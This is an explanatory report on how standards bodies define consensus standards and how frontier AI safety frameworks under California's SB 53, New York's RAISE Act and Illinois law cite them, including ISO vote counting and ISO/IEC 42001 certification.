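# Standards and industry best practices in frontier AI safety frameworks: what counts as a consensus standard

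## What a standard is and how consensus is established

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains the most capable AI models sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from them. These risks are usually help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. In most frameworks, the company names capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a person with little training through making a pathogen, and describes tests of how close a model is to them. It then commits to safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. These include filters against misuse, tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy), and sometimes a halt to release or training. Companies usually also state who makes these decisions and when they will revise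 the framework.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024, days before the AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies wrote these policies themselves, and no standards body approved them.

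Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The legislature did not define these terms. Standards organisations have their own working definitions, and rules for deciding when a group has reached agreement.

### Standard and consensus in ISO/IEC Guide 2

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. They define their basic vocabulary in Guide 2, and the current edition dates from November 2004 (ISO/IEC, 2004).

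HL7 UK, the British branch of a health-data standards organisation, reproduces the definition of a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. The document provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, in order to bring order to a field of activity. A practice that every company copies from its rivals is therefore not yet a standard, because nobody has approved a document. A company's own safety framework, however careful, is not a standard either. The definition does not require any particular level of strictness, so a text made up entirely of guidelines can qualify.

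An older definition, from ISO (1976), put more emphasis on substance: a standard had to be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience" and have the consensus or general approval of all the interests it affected. The current definition emphasises procedure, which makes it easier to write standards in fields where the science is unsettled, such as AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that a 2024 plan from NIST, the US standards agency, listed interpretability (techniques for working out why a model produces a given output) among the topics that need more basic research before standardisation.

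Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, repeats the Guide 2 definition in its entry *consensus* (2013). Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires an effort to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus need not imply unanimity.

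Each qualifier in that definition leaves room for judgement. An objection is not substantial if it concerns the wording of a footnote, and it is not sustained if the objector drops it after a discussion. But if a group of biosecurity specialists objects at every meeting that a draft on model testing ignores pathogens, whether there is consensus depends on whether the specialists are an "important part" of the interests concerned. The definition includes no test for deciding that.

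### The five tests

US federal policy gives more detail about the process. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies, lists five attributes that a voluntary consensus standards body builds into its process:

- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, under transparent procedures.
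- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeal: participants can bring a procedural complaint to an impartial process.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of comments and objections.

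The appeal covers procedure only, so a participant can appeal because they never received the draft, but not because they think the committee picked the wrong test method. The Circular's consensus test is also looser than the one in Guide 2, because it lacks the clause about sustained opposition. If an important group objected to the end, the Circular's test would still be met as long as the body had handled the objections fairly and most participants agreed, but Guide 2's test would not.

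Congress gave the policy a statutory basis in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their regulation and purchasing instead of "government-unique" standards, which the government develops for its own use, unless a consensus standard would conflict with law or be otherwise impractical. An agency that relies on an exception must report its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget, through NIST. "Impractical" is defined broadly and covers a standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, or that would be more burdensome or less useful than another. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency can adopt a standard from elsewhere, write one itself, or ask a standards organisation to start work on one.

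The Act and the Circular bind federal agencies. They do not specify which documents a private developer or the state of California should cite, and the Office states that the Circular gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The five tests are useful here as a yardstick, though they also appear in other federal law. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, an antitrust statute, defines a standards development organisation by the same attributes (Contreras, 2019).

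The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that accredits standards developers in the United States, applies similar criteria, called the Essential Requirements. In 2014, when the budget office proposed revising the Circular, ANSI said in a webinar that a body that met the Essential Requirements would also meet the Circular's definition, according to the Essential Patent Blog. By ANSI's customary measure of balance, no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety-related standard.

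The reference point for international standards is a decision that a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee took in 2000. ISO/IEC (2026) list its six principles in their current procedures: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension. These overlap with the five tests, but the WTO wrote them with international trade in mind. Openness means that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join. Impartiality means that the process favours no particular supplier, country or region. Coherence means not duplicating another body's work, and the development dimension means helping poorer countries take part. The WTO list does not include a separate right of appeal, but ISO and IEC provide one in their own rules.

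None of these lists includes free public access to the finished standard, so a standard can be developed through an open process and still cost money to read. ISO and IEC get part of their funding from selling standards, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* counts the paywall among the weaknesses of their model.

### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee of Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which ISO and IEC run together. Its procedure changed this month. ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its members on 1 May that a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the rulebook for technical work, would replace the two organisations' separate rules from 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) repeated the announcement to the joint committee, whose own supplement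 to the rules is discontinued.

A standard can begin as a preliminary work item, an idea that a group of experts explores before anyone commits to a project. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC cancel the item if it doesn't reach the proposal stage within 24 months. At the proposal stage, committee members vote on whether to start the project. The vote lasts twelve weeks, or eight if the chair chooses the shorter period after consulting the proposer and the central office.

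Once members accept the proposal, a working group of experts writes a working draft. National bodies then comment on a committee draft. The new rules let the chair skip this stage without a committee decision, which saves time but removes one round of objections. At the enquiry stage, all the national members, including those outside the committee, vote on a Draft International Standard. If it passes, a final draft goes to a last yes-or-no vote before publication. The new Directives give members six weeks for this vote, according to extracts published by the Japanese standards organisations (JISC/JSA, 2026), while an older ISO guide gives two months.

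A project has 36 months to reach approval. ISO and IEC can extend that once for an International Standard, by up to twelve months, and they cancel projects that run out of time. A standard that used all the time allowed would take a little over six years: 24 months for the preliminary stage, about three for a twelve-week ballot, and 48 for the extended project. The ordinary three-year limit is about as long as safety frameworks have existed.

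Standards can also become outdated after publication. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* gives five years as the usual interval between revisions, though a committee can begin sooner. From May 2027, ISO will replace its systematic reviews with "stability dates". The committee will have to decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a document before its stability date.

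ISO and IEC also have a shorter route, a new Adoption Process, which lets them take over a document that somebody else has written if it fills a recognised gap in their programme. Proposals can come from their own committees, from organisations in formal liaison with them, and from "Recognized Submitters". The process replaces two older routes, one of which was specific to JTC 1.

### Counting the votes on a draft

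According to ISO's guide to voting, a draft is approved at the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, from inside or outside the committee, are against. Participating members, or P-members, are the national bodies that have signed up to work on the committee's subjects, and they are obliged to vote. ISO mentions no change to these thresholds in its list of the main changes for 2026, but it does clarify that abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments are not counted.

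The table works through some imaginary results for a committee with 30 participating members.

| P-members, for–against | Other members, for–against | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–9 | none | 70% | 30% | fails |
| 24–6 | none | 80% | 20% | passes |
| 21–9, three of the nine without technical comments | none | 78% (21 of 27) | 22% (6 of 27) | passes |
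| 24–6 | 4–6 | 80% | 30% | fails |
| 18–12 | 20–0 | 60% | 24% | fails |

A draft with 21 votes in favor and 9 against has the required two-thirds majority but still fails, because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes always decides the outcome, and eight of thirty valid votes are enough to block a draft. Negative votes count only if they come with technical reasons. If three of the nine opponents give none, the count becomes 21 to 6 and the draft passes.

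The last two rows show why there are two conditions. Countries that took no part in writing a draft can help to block it, but they cannot push it through against the committee's wishes because their votes do not count towards the two-thirds. ISO (2026) simplifies the rule in its July bulletin to approval by at least 75 per cent of the members casting a vote. The last draft would pass by that measure, with 38 votes out of 50.

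A draft that fails the vote goes back to the committee for more work. A draft that passes may still not have consensus as Guide 2 defines it, because that definition concerns interests, while the votes are cast by countries. Each national body consults companies, researchers, public agencies and anyone else who takes part, then settles on a position and casts one vote. A result of 24 to 6 therefore doesn't show whether AI developers, or the people who worry about them, supported the draft.

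### Unanimity without the tests, and the tests without unanimity

Suppose five AI companies publish a joint paper on how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, and their experts agree on every line. The paper may still meet few of the Circular's criteria. If only those five companies could take part, the process lacked openness. It also lacked balance, because developers made all the decisions. Unless the companies published their procedures and gave outsiders a way to object and to complain, the process lacked due process and appeal as well.

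A standard on the same subject that an ISO/IEC committee adopts by 24 votes to 6 can pass all five tests, even if the six remain dissatisfied. The tests require that the six had the drafts in time, that the committee dealt with their objections fairly, and that they could appeal if it broke the rules. Under Guide 2, it would also matter whether the six represented an important interest and objected on a point of substance.

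An industry group can qualify as a standards development organisation if it opens participation to others and adopts proper procedures, and whether it has done so is a matter of evidence. In a lawsuit Contreras describes, the testing company NSS brought antitrust claims against AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for testing anti-malware software. AMTSO asked the court to dismiss some of the claims, arguing that the 2004 Act protected it as a standards development organisation. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened to oppose dismissal, arguing that whether AMTSO met the definition was an open question of fact.

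The five companies also have some advantages. They may know more about the models than anyone on the ISO/IEC committee, and they can revise their paper as soon as next month. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares several groups of countries that might set standards for frontier AI. It rates a globally inclusive model, with SC 42's current membership, high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed of response. It rates a smaller group, the signatories of a declaration at the Seoul summit, low on legitimacy but high on expertise and speed. These ratings are one paper's judgement and concern governments, but companies face much the same trade-off.

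A standard can meet every procedural requirement and still contain nothing useful against a catastrophic risk. The Office of Management and Budget gives agencies factors for choosing a standard that cover both substance and procedure. The first is whether the standard is effective and suitable, including how it protects public health and safety. The next is how far the standards body showed the five attributes.

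### Five kinds of document

The documents that a developer might cite in a safety framework fall into five kinds, according to who settles the text.

- Formal consensus standard: a standards body approves it under published rules that meet the five tests. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, is an example.
- Government guidance: a public agency writes it for voluntary use, often after asking for comments, and keeps the last word. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework belongs here.
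- Code of practice: a public authority invites experts and interested parties to draw up commitments, which companies can then sign. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models.
- Consortium document: the members of an industry group write it and approve it among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports of this kind.
- Research report: named authors or an institute publish their own findings and recommendations, as the research organisation RAND did in 2024 on protecting model weights from theft.

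A document's name is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. In its 1976 vocabulary, ISO allowed a technical specification to take the form of a code of practice, so a "code" can be a formal standard if the right body approved it in the right way. Conversely, an ISO number doesn't guarantee that a document went through the enquiry vote, because ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications, Publicly Available Specifications and Technical Reports, which go to final approval without it. The Circular excludes "institutional codes of ethics" from its definition of a standard, so a company's statement of its own values would not count, whatever the company calls it.

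A document can also move from one category to another. If a liaison organisation proposed a consortium's testing guide under the new Adoption Process and the guide was approved, it would become an International Standard with much the same text, but a different set of people would have had the chance to object to it.

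## California's duty to describe how standards are incorporated

A developer writing a safety framework for California can cite any of these five kinds of document, because the legislature did not specify which of them count. The duty to describe how standards are incorporated comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created by Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

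### What the clause requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The other nine are capability thresholds, mitigations, review before deployment, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

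The statute's verb, "approaches", is weak, and a paraphrase can easily drop it. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the company describes how it "incorporates" standards, which assumes that it incorporates some. Under the enacted wording, a developer could arguably write that it looked at the available standards, found none that deals with catastrophic risk, and used none.

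The state could argue from the drafting history that some incorporation is compulsory, though the argument is not a strong one. An earlier version of the bill made some subjects explicitly conditional by requiring developers to describe how, "if at all", they excluded certain models, and "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties. The enacted clause on standards has no such qualifier. But the drafters also removed those qualifiers from the other subjects and put the single verb "approaches" in front of the whole list, so they may only have been simplifying the wording.

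The Act defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but none of the three sources. "National standards" could mean only documents that a national standards body has approved, or it could also include guidance from a federal agency. The Act does not specify which nation. "International standards" has a fairly settled meaning in trade policy, through the WTO principles, but the legislature did not refer to them. "Industry-consensus best practices" is the hardest to define. The industry could be the handful of companies that the Act covers or everyone who trains AI models, and the Act does not specify who decides whether the industry agrees or whether the practices must be written down.

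### How the clause entered the bill

California's previous frontier AI bill was more prescriptive. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. It would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He then appointed a working group of academics and policy experts. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

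The standards clause was added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, summarised the bill as it stood on 8 July. That version would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" covering nine subjects "in specific detail", but standards were not among them. It mentioned standards only in a separate provision, which let the Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer in line with "widely accepted national and international standards". The version of 5 September contained the clause in its final wording, according to the committee's next analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

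Legislators weakened much of the bill over the same summer to address opponents' concerns. The September analysis lists the changes. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which the committee had proposed only in July, and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith. They also deleted the phrase "in specific detail". However, they strengthened one requirement. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the September text added that developers must comply with them.

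The committee did not think the new clause made SB 53 a law that sets standards. Its July analysis said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The September analysis repeated the sentence almost word for word, although the bill now contained the clause. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also contrasted the bill's publication duties with "dictating safety standards".

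### Standards and best practices elsewhere in the Act

The California Legislature used similar terms in four other parts of the Act, which give some clues to what it meant. In the opening findings, it said that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". They had done this without any standards body. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener likewise described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. So a best practice, as the legislature uses the term, can come from what leading companies do. It need not be universal, because the legislature also said in the same finding that not all developers report consistently.

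However, the finding refers to an "industry best practice", without the word "consensus". The word is also missing from the provision on transparency reports, which developers must publish with each new model. Under that provision, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices". Courts often presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in one statute. On that basis, "industry-consensus" should require wider agreement than "industry" alone, but the Act does not specify how much wider.

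The rules on incident reporting show how the legislature could have given an outside document legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it does what the document requires, and violates the Act if it does not. The Office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

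A developer gets no such benefit from citing a standard in its framework. However many standards it is certified to, it must still address the other nine subjects. The incident-reporting rules also refer to guidance documents that "state" standards, which supports citing government guidance as a national standard. But the legislature expressly mentioned guidance documents in those rules and left them out of the clause on frameworks.

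The last use is in the yearly review of definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" so that they reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards". The Department can suggest a new computing threshold, but the Act does not require it to work out what an industry-consensus best practice is. The Department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

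### From a citation to a penalty

A reference to a standard can lead to a penalty in three ways:

1. The developer publishes a framework that does not describe its approach to standards at all. It has then failed to publish "a compliant document".
2. The developer promises in its framework to follow a standard and doesn't. It has then failed to comply with its own framework.
3. The developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, or about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. This could be in the framework itself, in a transparency report or in an interview.

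Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so if a company skipped the same promised test before three releases, the Attorney General could claim three violations and the company could argue that there was only one.

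The good-faith exception covers only statements that were also reasonable under the circumstances, not failures to comply. If a company's safety team honestly and reasonably believed that an outside laboratory had finished its tests, the company has a defence for announcing that they were finished. It has no such defence for the missing tests if it promised them in its framework, although a court could treat the violation as less severe.

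Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and outsiders will rarely know whether a company follows the standards it cites. The Act's whistleblower rules may therefore matter more here than its publication rules. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against those who have reasonable cause to believe what they report. For example, an engineer on the testing team could report that the company had stopped following a standard it claimed to meet.

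The Act does not expressly authorize the Attorney General, or anyone else, to define the three sources by regulation. Unless the legislature amends the Act, the courts will ultimately decide how those sources are defined.

### "We conform to X" and "we take X into account"

The wording a developer uses to cite a standard determines how much it has promised. Suppose a standard, X, covers testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons. Among many other things, it requires an outside laboratory to test each model before release. The table shows four ways a developer could cite X.

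| Wording in the framework | What would breach it | What the Attorney General would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "We conform to X." | Missing any requirement of X that applies | A gap between X and the company's practice |
| "We conform to X except for outside testing, for the reasons below." | Missing any other requirement that applies | A gap somewhere else in X |
| "We take X into account." | Ignoring X altogether | That nobody considered X |
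| "We have reviewed X and do not use it." | Little, because the company has promised nothing | That the review never took place |

Suppose the company then rushes to release a model after running only its own tests. If it wrote "we conform to X" in its framework, it has probably failed to comply with that framework. If its transparency report for the model also claims that it followed the framework, that is a second possible violation, and the penalties for both could total up to $2 million. The Attorney General would not have to show that outside testing would have found anything or that anyone was harmed.

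If the company wrote "we take X into account", it is in a much better position. Its evidence of compliance can be the minutes of a meeting where managers discussed outside testing and decided against it. The Attorney General would have a case only if nobody at the company had considered the standard, which would also make the statement false.

The Act thus rewards vague wording, because a company that makes a precise promise takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, even if both run the same tests. Companies still have reasons to be precise, since customers, insurers and their own staff may want to know what they do. The version with a stated exception is a reasonable compromise, because readers can see where the company departs from X and the rest of the promise remains enforceable.

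A precise citation can still be hard for the public to check. The Act requires a developer to publish its framework, but it doesn't require the standards cited there to be free to read. If one costs money, a reader without a copy knows that the company has promised to follow it but not what the standard requires.

### When a cited standard changes

Standards bodies revise their documents, so a company can cite a standard in two ways. A dated reference, such as "X:2025", names a fixed edition. An undated reference, such as "X", means whatever edition is current.

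If the standards body publishes a new edition of X on 1 March 2027 that requires tests every three months instead of every six, a company that cited X:2025 does not have to test more often, because its promise still refers to the old edition. The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it should come across the new edition within twelve months. It could decide to keep the old one, though its framework would start to look out of date.

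If a company cited X without a date and promised to conform to the current edition, its promise changed on 1 March, even though the company did not edit its framework and may have had no part in the vote on the new edition. The Act provides no transition period, so unless X includes one, the company could be in breach as soon as it misses a test under the new schedule.

It is less clear whether the developer must also tell the public when a cited standard changes. A developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework must publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. The legislature did not mention changes in cited standards. On a literal reading, the developer has not modified its framework, because the standards body made the change and the framework's wording is the same. On a broader reading, the framework consists of the developer's protocols for managing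 risk, and doubling the frequency of tests materially changes those protocols. Courts must interpret the Act liberally to further its purposes, which include transparency, and this supports the broader reading.

The company's response could settle the matter. If it changes its procedures to match the new edition, it has chosen to modify its protocols, and it would be safer to publish the change and the reason for it. If it keeps testing every six months, it needs to rewrite the citation, which would also be a material modification. That justification might be awkward, because the company would have to explain publicly why it did not want to follow the new edition.

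A company can avoid most of this by citing a dated edition and promising to review any new one within a fixed time, say six months. Its commitments then change only when it decides to change them, and the public gets a notice when it does. But the company can stay on an old edition for years. The standards body may also withdraw the standard while the company's framework still cites it.

### New York and Illinois

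Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have copied the law's clause on standards.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025, but the state rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it applies from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's framework requirements as copied from California's.

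New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's duty with some changes in wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the incorporation of standards. "In detail" brings back something close to the "specific detail" that California dropped. "Handles" also suggests that the developer is doing something, whereas California's "approaches" could describe an attitude. It would be harder to satisfy New York with a sentence such as "we take relevant standards into account", which doesn't identify a standard or describe what the company does with it. Since a company will probably prefer to publish one framework for the whole country, New York's wording could raise the level of detail in California too.

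New York also has stronger means of enforcement. A new office within the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, so it may be able to clarify what the three sources are. No Californian agency has an express power to do this. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California. New York's law also omits the line in California's that encourages developers to follow industry best practices in their transparency reports.

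Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois will require frameworks from 1 January 2028 and that its law includes the clause on standards. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, repeats California's wording exactly, including the word "approaches".

Illinois differs mainly in requiring audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that every large frontier developer will have to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. Under the engrossed text, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports any material deviations, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report. Someone outside the company would then routinely compare its citations with its conduct,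 without waiting for a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the engrossed text does not define. In financial auditing, it refers to an established body of professional rules, but auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent with the same standing.

Illinois also took federal equivalence further than California. The engrossed text lets a developer comply with the whole Act, not just its incident-reporting rules, by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. But the state can designate one only if it requires independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law. A purely voluntary federal guideline would probably not qualify.

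### Describing standards or setting them

A developer can comply with California's clause while citing few standards and making few commitments. Critics of the law see this as a reason to let public agencies set and enforce standards. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting processes and hold companies to the results. The standards could draw on best practices that emerge from the companies' own commitments, and would include minimum safety measures. The group also complains that SB 53 "lacks updateability". The legislature recognised that the Act could become outdated, but responded by asking an agency for a yearly report.

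The paper described the original RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since replaced that text with California's approach. The change suggests that such a mandate is hard to get through a state government, though it does not refute the paper's argument.

Supporters of SB 53 presented its lack of prescribed standards as a strength. In a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project (one of the bill's sponsors) and a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that the bill did not "prescribe specific technical standards" and only required companies to be transparent about their approaches. They added that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs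 California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic, which would have to comply, was the first large AI company to endorse the bill.

The best argument for this approach is that it lets companies adopt better methods as they appear. Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An ISO/IEC standard can take three years or more to reach approval, so a legislature that made one compulsory might require a test method that researchers had already abandoned. Having companies describe what they do instead also lets everyone else see which methods are spreading.

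This works only if the descriptions are specific enough to compare. If ten developers each wrote only that they "consider relevant industry standards," neither an agency nor a competitor could tell which practices the industry has accepted. New York's demand for detail could help, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a standard first. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation also partly answers the argument about timing, because an agency could start from existing commitments. The agency would still have to decide which commitments were good enough to impose on everyone, and it would have to revise them quickly.

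Parts of the industry have objected to having to meet requirements before anyone has written the standards. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives that opposed SB 53, also criticised the Illinois audits. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety compliance "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to the Daily Herald.

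Auditing a framework against standards can be difficult, but how difficult depends partly on what the company writes. If a company promises in its framework to conform to a named edition of a standard, the auditor can check each requirement. If it promises only to take standards into account, the auditor can confirm that somebody considered them, and the company could pass its audit without meeting any of them.

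## ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk-management standards

A developer that wants to cite a formal consensus standard on AI will probably start with ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO's earlier management system standards for quality and information security, so a company that follows one of those can add AI to its existing procedures.

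### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is for any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. A hospital that buys a scheduling tool can apply it, and so can a company that trains frontier models. The requirements fall under seven headings:

- Context: the organisation decides which of its activities the system covers and whose expectations it will address.
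- Leadership: top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Planning: the organisation sets risk criteria, plans how it will assess risks and impacts, and chooses controls.
- Support: it provides money, competent staff and records.
- Operation: it carries out the assessments and applies the controls.
- Performance evaluation: it monitors results, runs internal audits and reports to management.
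- Improvement: it corrects failures to meet the requirements and deals with their causes.

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a review before release. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas's guide to the annex. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. It can also add its own controls.

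ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a lot of freedom in how they meet its requirements. Its introduction states that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience.

### How certification works

An accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent, and a certifier audits a company and certifies its management system if it meets the standard. In the United States, the accreditation body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reported that 15 certifiers had applied. Britain and the Netherlands also have accreditation bodies for the standard, and BSI (2026), the British standards company, announced in March that it was the first certifier to hold accreditation in all three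 countries.

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists the rules that certifiers must follow. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems in general. It provides for a two-stage first audit, a return visit at least once a year, and a new full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for audits of AI management systems.

The compliance firm Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate. *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (Corporate Compliance Insights, October 2024) reported that Schellman was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman therefore qualified before the AI-specific audit rules came out. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself "one of the first frontier AI labs" to get one, without naming any others.

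The announcement also doesn't specify which products or teams the certificate covers, though Anthropic has posted the certificate in its online Trust Center. Each organisation sets the scope of its own management system, and if that system covers only part of a larger company, the standard defines the "organisation" as only that part. A developer could therefore get a certificate for its customer-service products without an audit of the team that trains its frontier models. Because two developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may have had very different activities audited, a safety framework that cites a certificate should state its scope.

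### A dangerous-capability decision under the standard

Suppose a developer whose management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has to decide whether to release a new model. Tests show that the model can guide people with little training through several steps of making a pathogen.

If the model falls within the management system's scope, the company must assess its risks. Schellman says the assessment must cover likelihood and impact, including consequences for society, and compare the results with the organisation's risk criteria. The company must therefore have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the standard doesn't set the threshold. NIST mapped its AI framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and it matched the clauses on risk assessment and treatment to the part of its framework about deciding how much risk management is needed "based on the organization's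 risk tolerance".

Two companies with the same model and test results can reach different release decisions and both conform to ISO/IEC 42001, provided they properly document their criteria, assessments and controls. For example, both might estimate that release would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. If Company A's criteria rule out any such risk above 1 in 100,000, it has to cut the risk tenfold or withhold the model. If Company B's criteria accept up to 1 in 1,000, it can release the model the same day.

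An auditor could still catch some serious failures. If Company A released the model without further safeguards, it would break its own criteria and have to correct the problem and look for the cause. An auditor could also object if Company B had no record of how it reached its estimate. But the standard sets no capability threshold, prescribes no test for biological knowledge, and has no rule requiring either company to stop training or withhold a model. Company A could also loosen its criteria next year, as long as it followed its own procedure for changing them.

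A developer that writes "we conform to ISO/IEC 42001" in its Californian framework is mainly promising to document its processes and follow them. The developer decides how much risk those processes allow.

### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

Two other standards deal with risk management more directly. ISO 31000, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers risks of every kind in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies the ISO 31000 approach to AI. Both give guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that a certifier can audit. The notes to ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with risk management.

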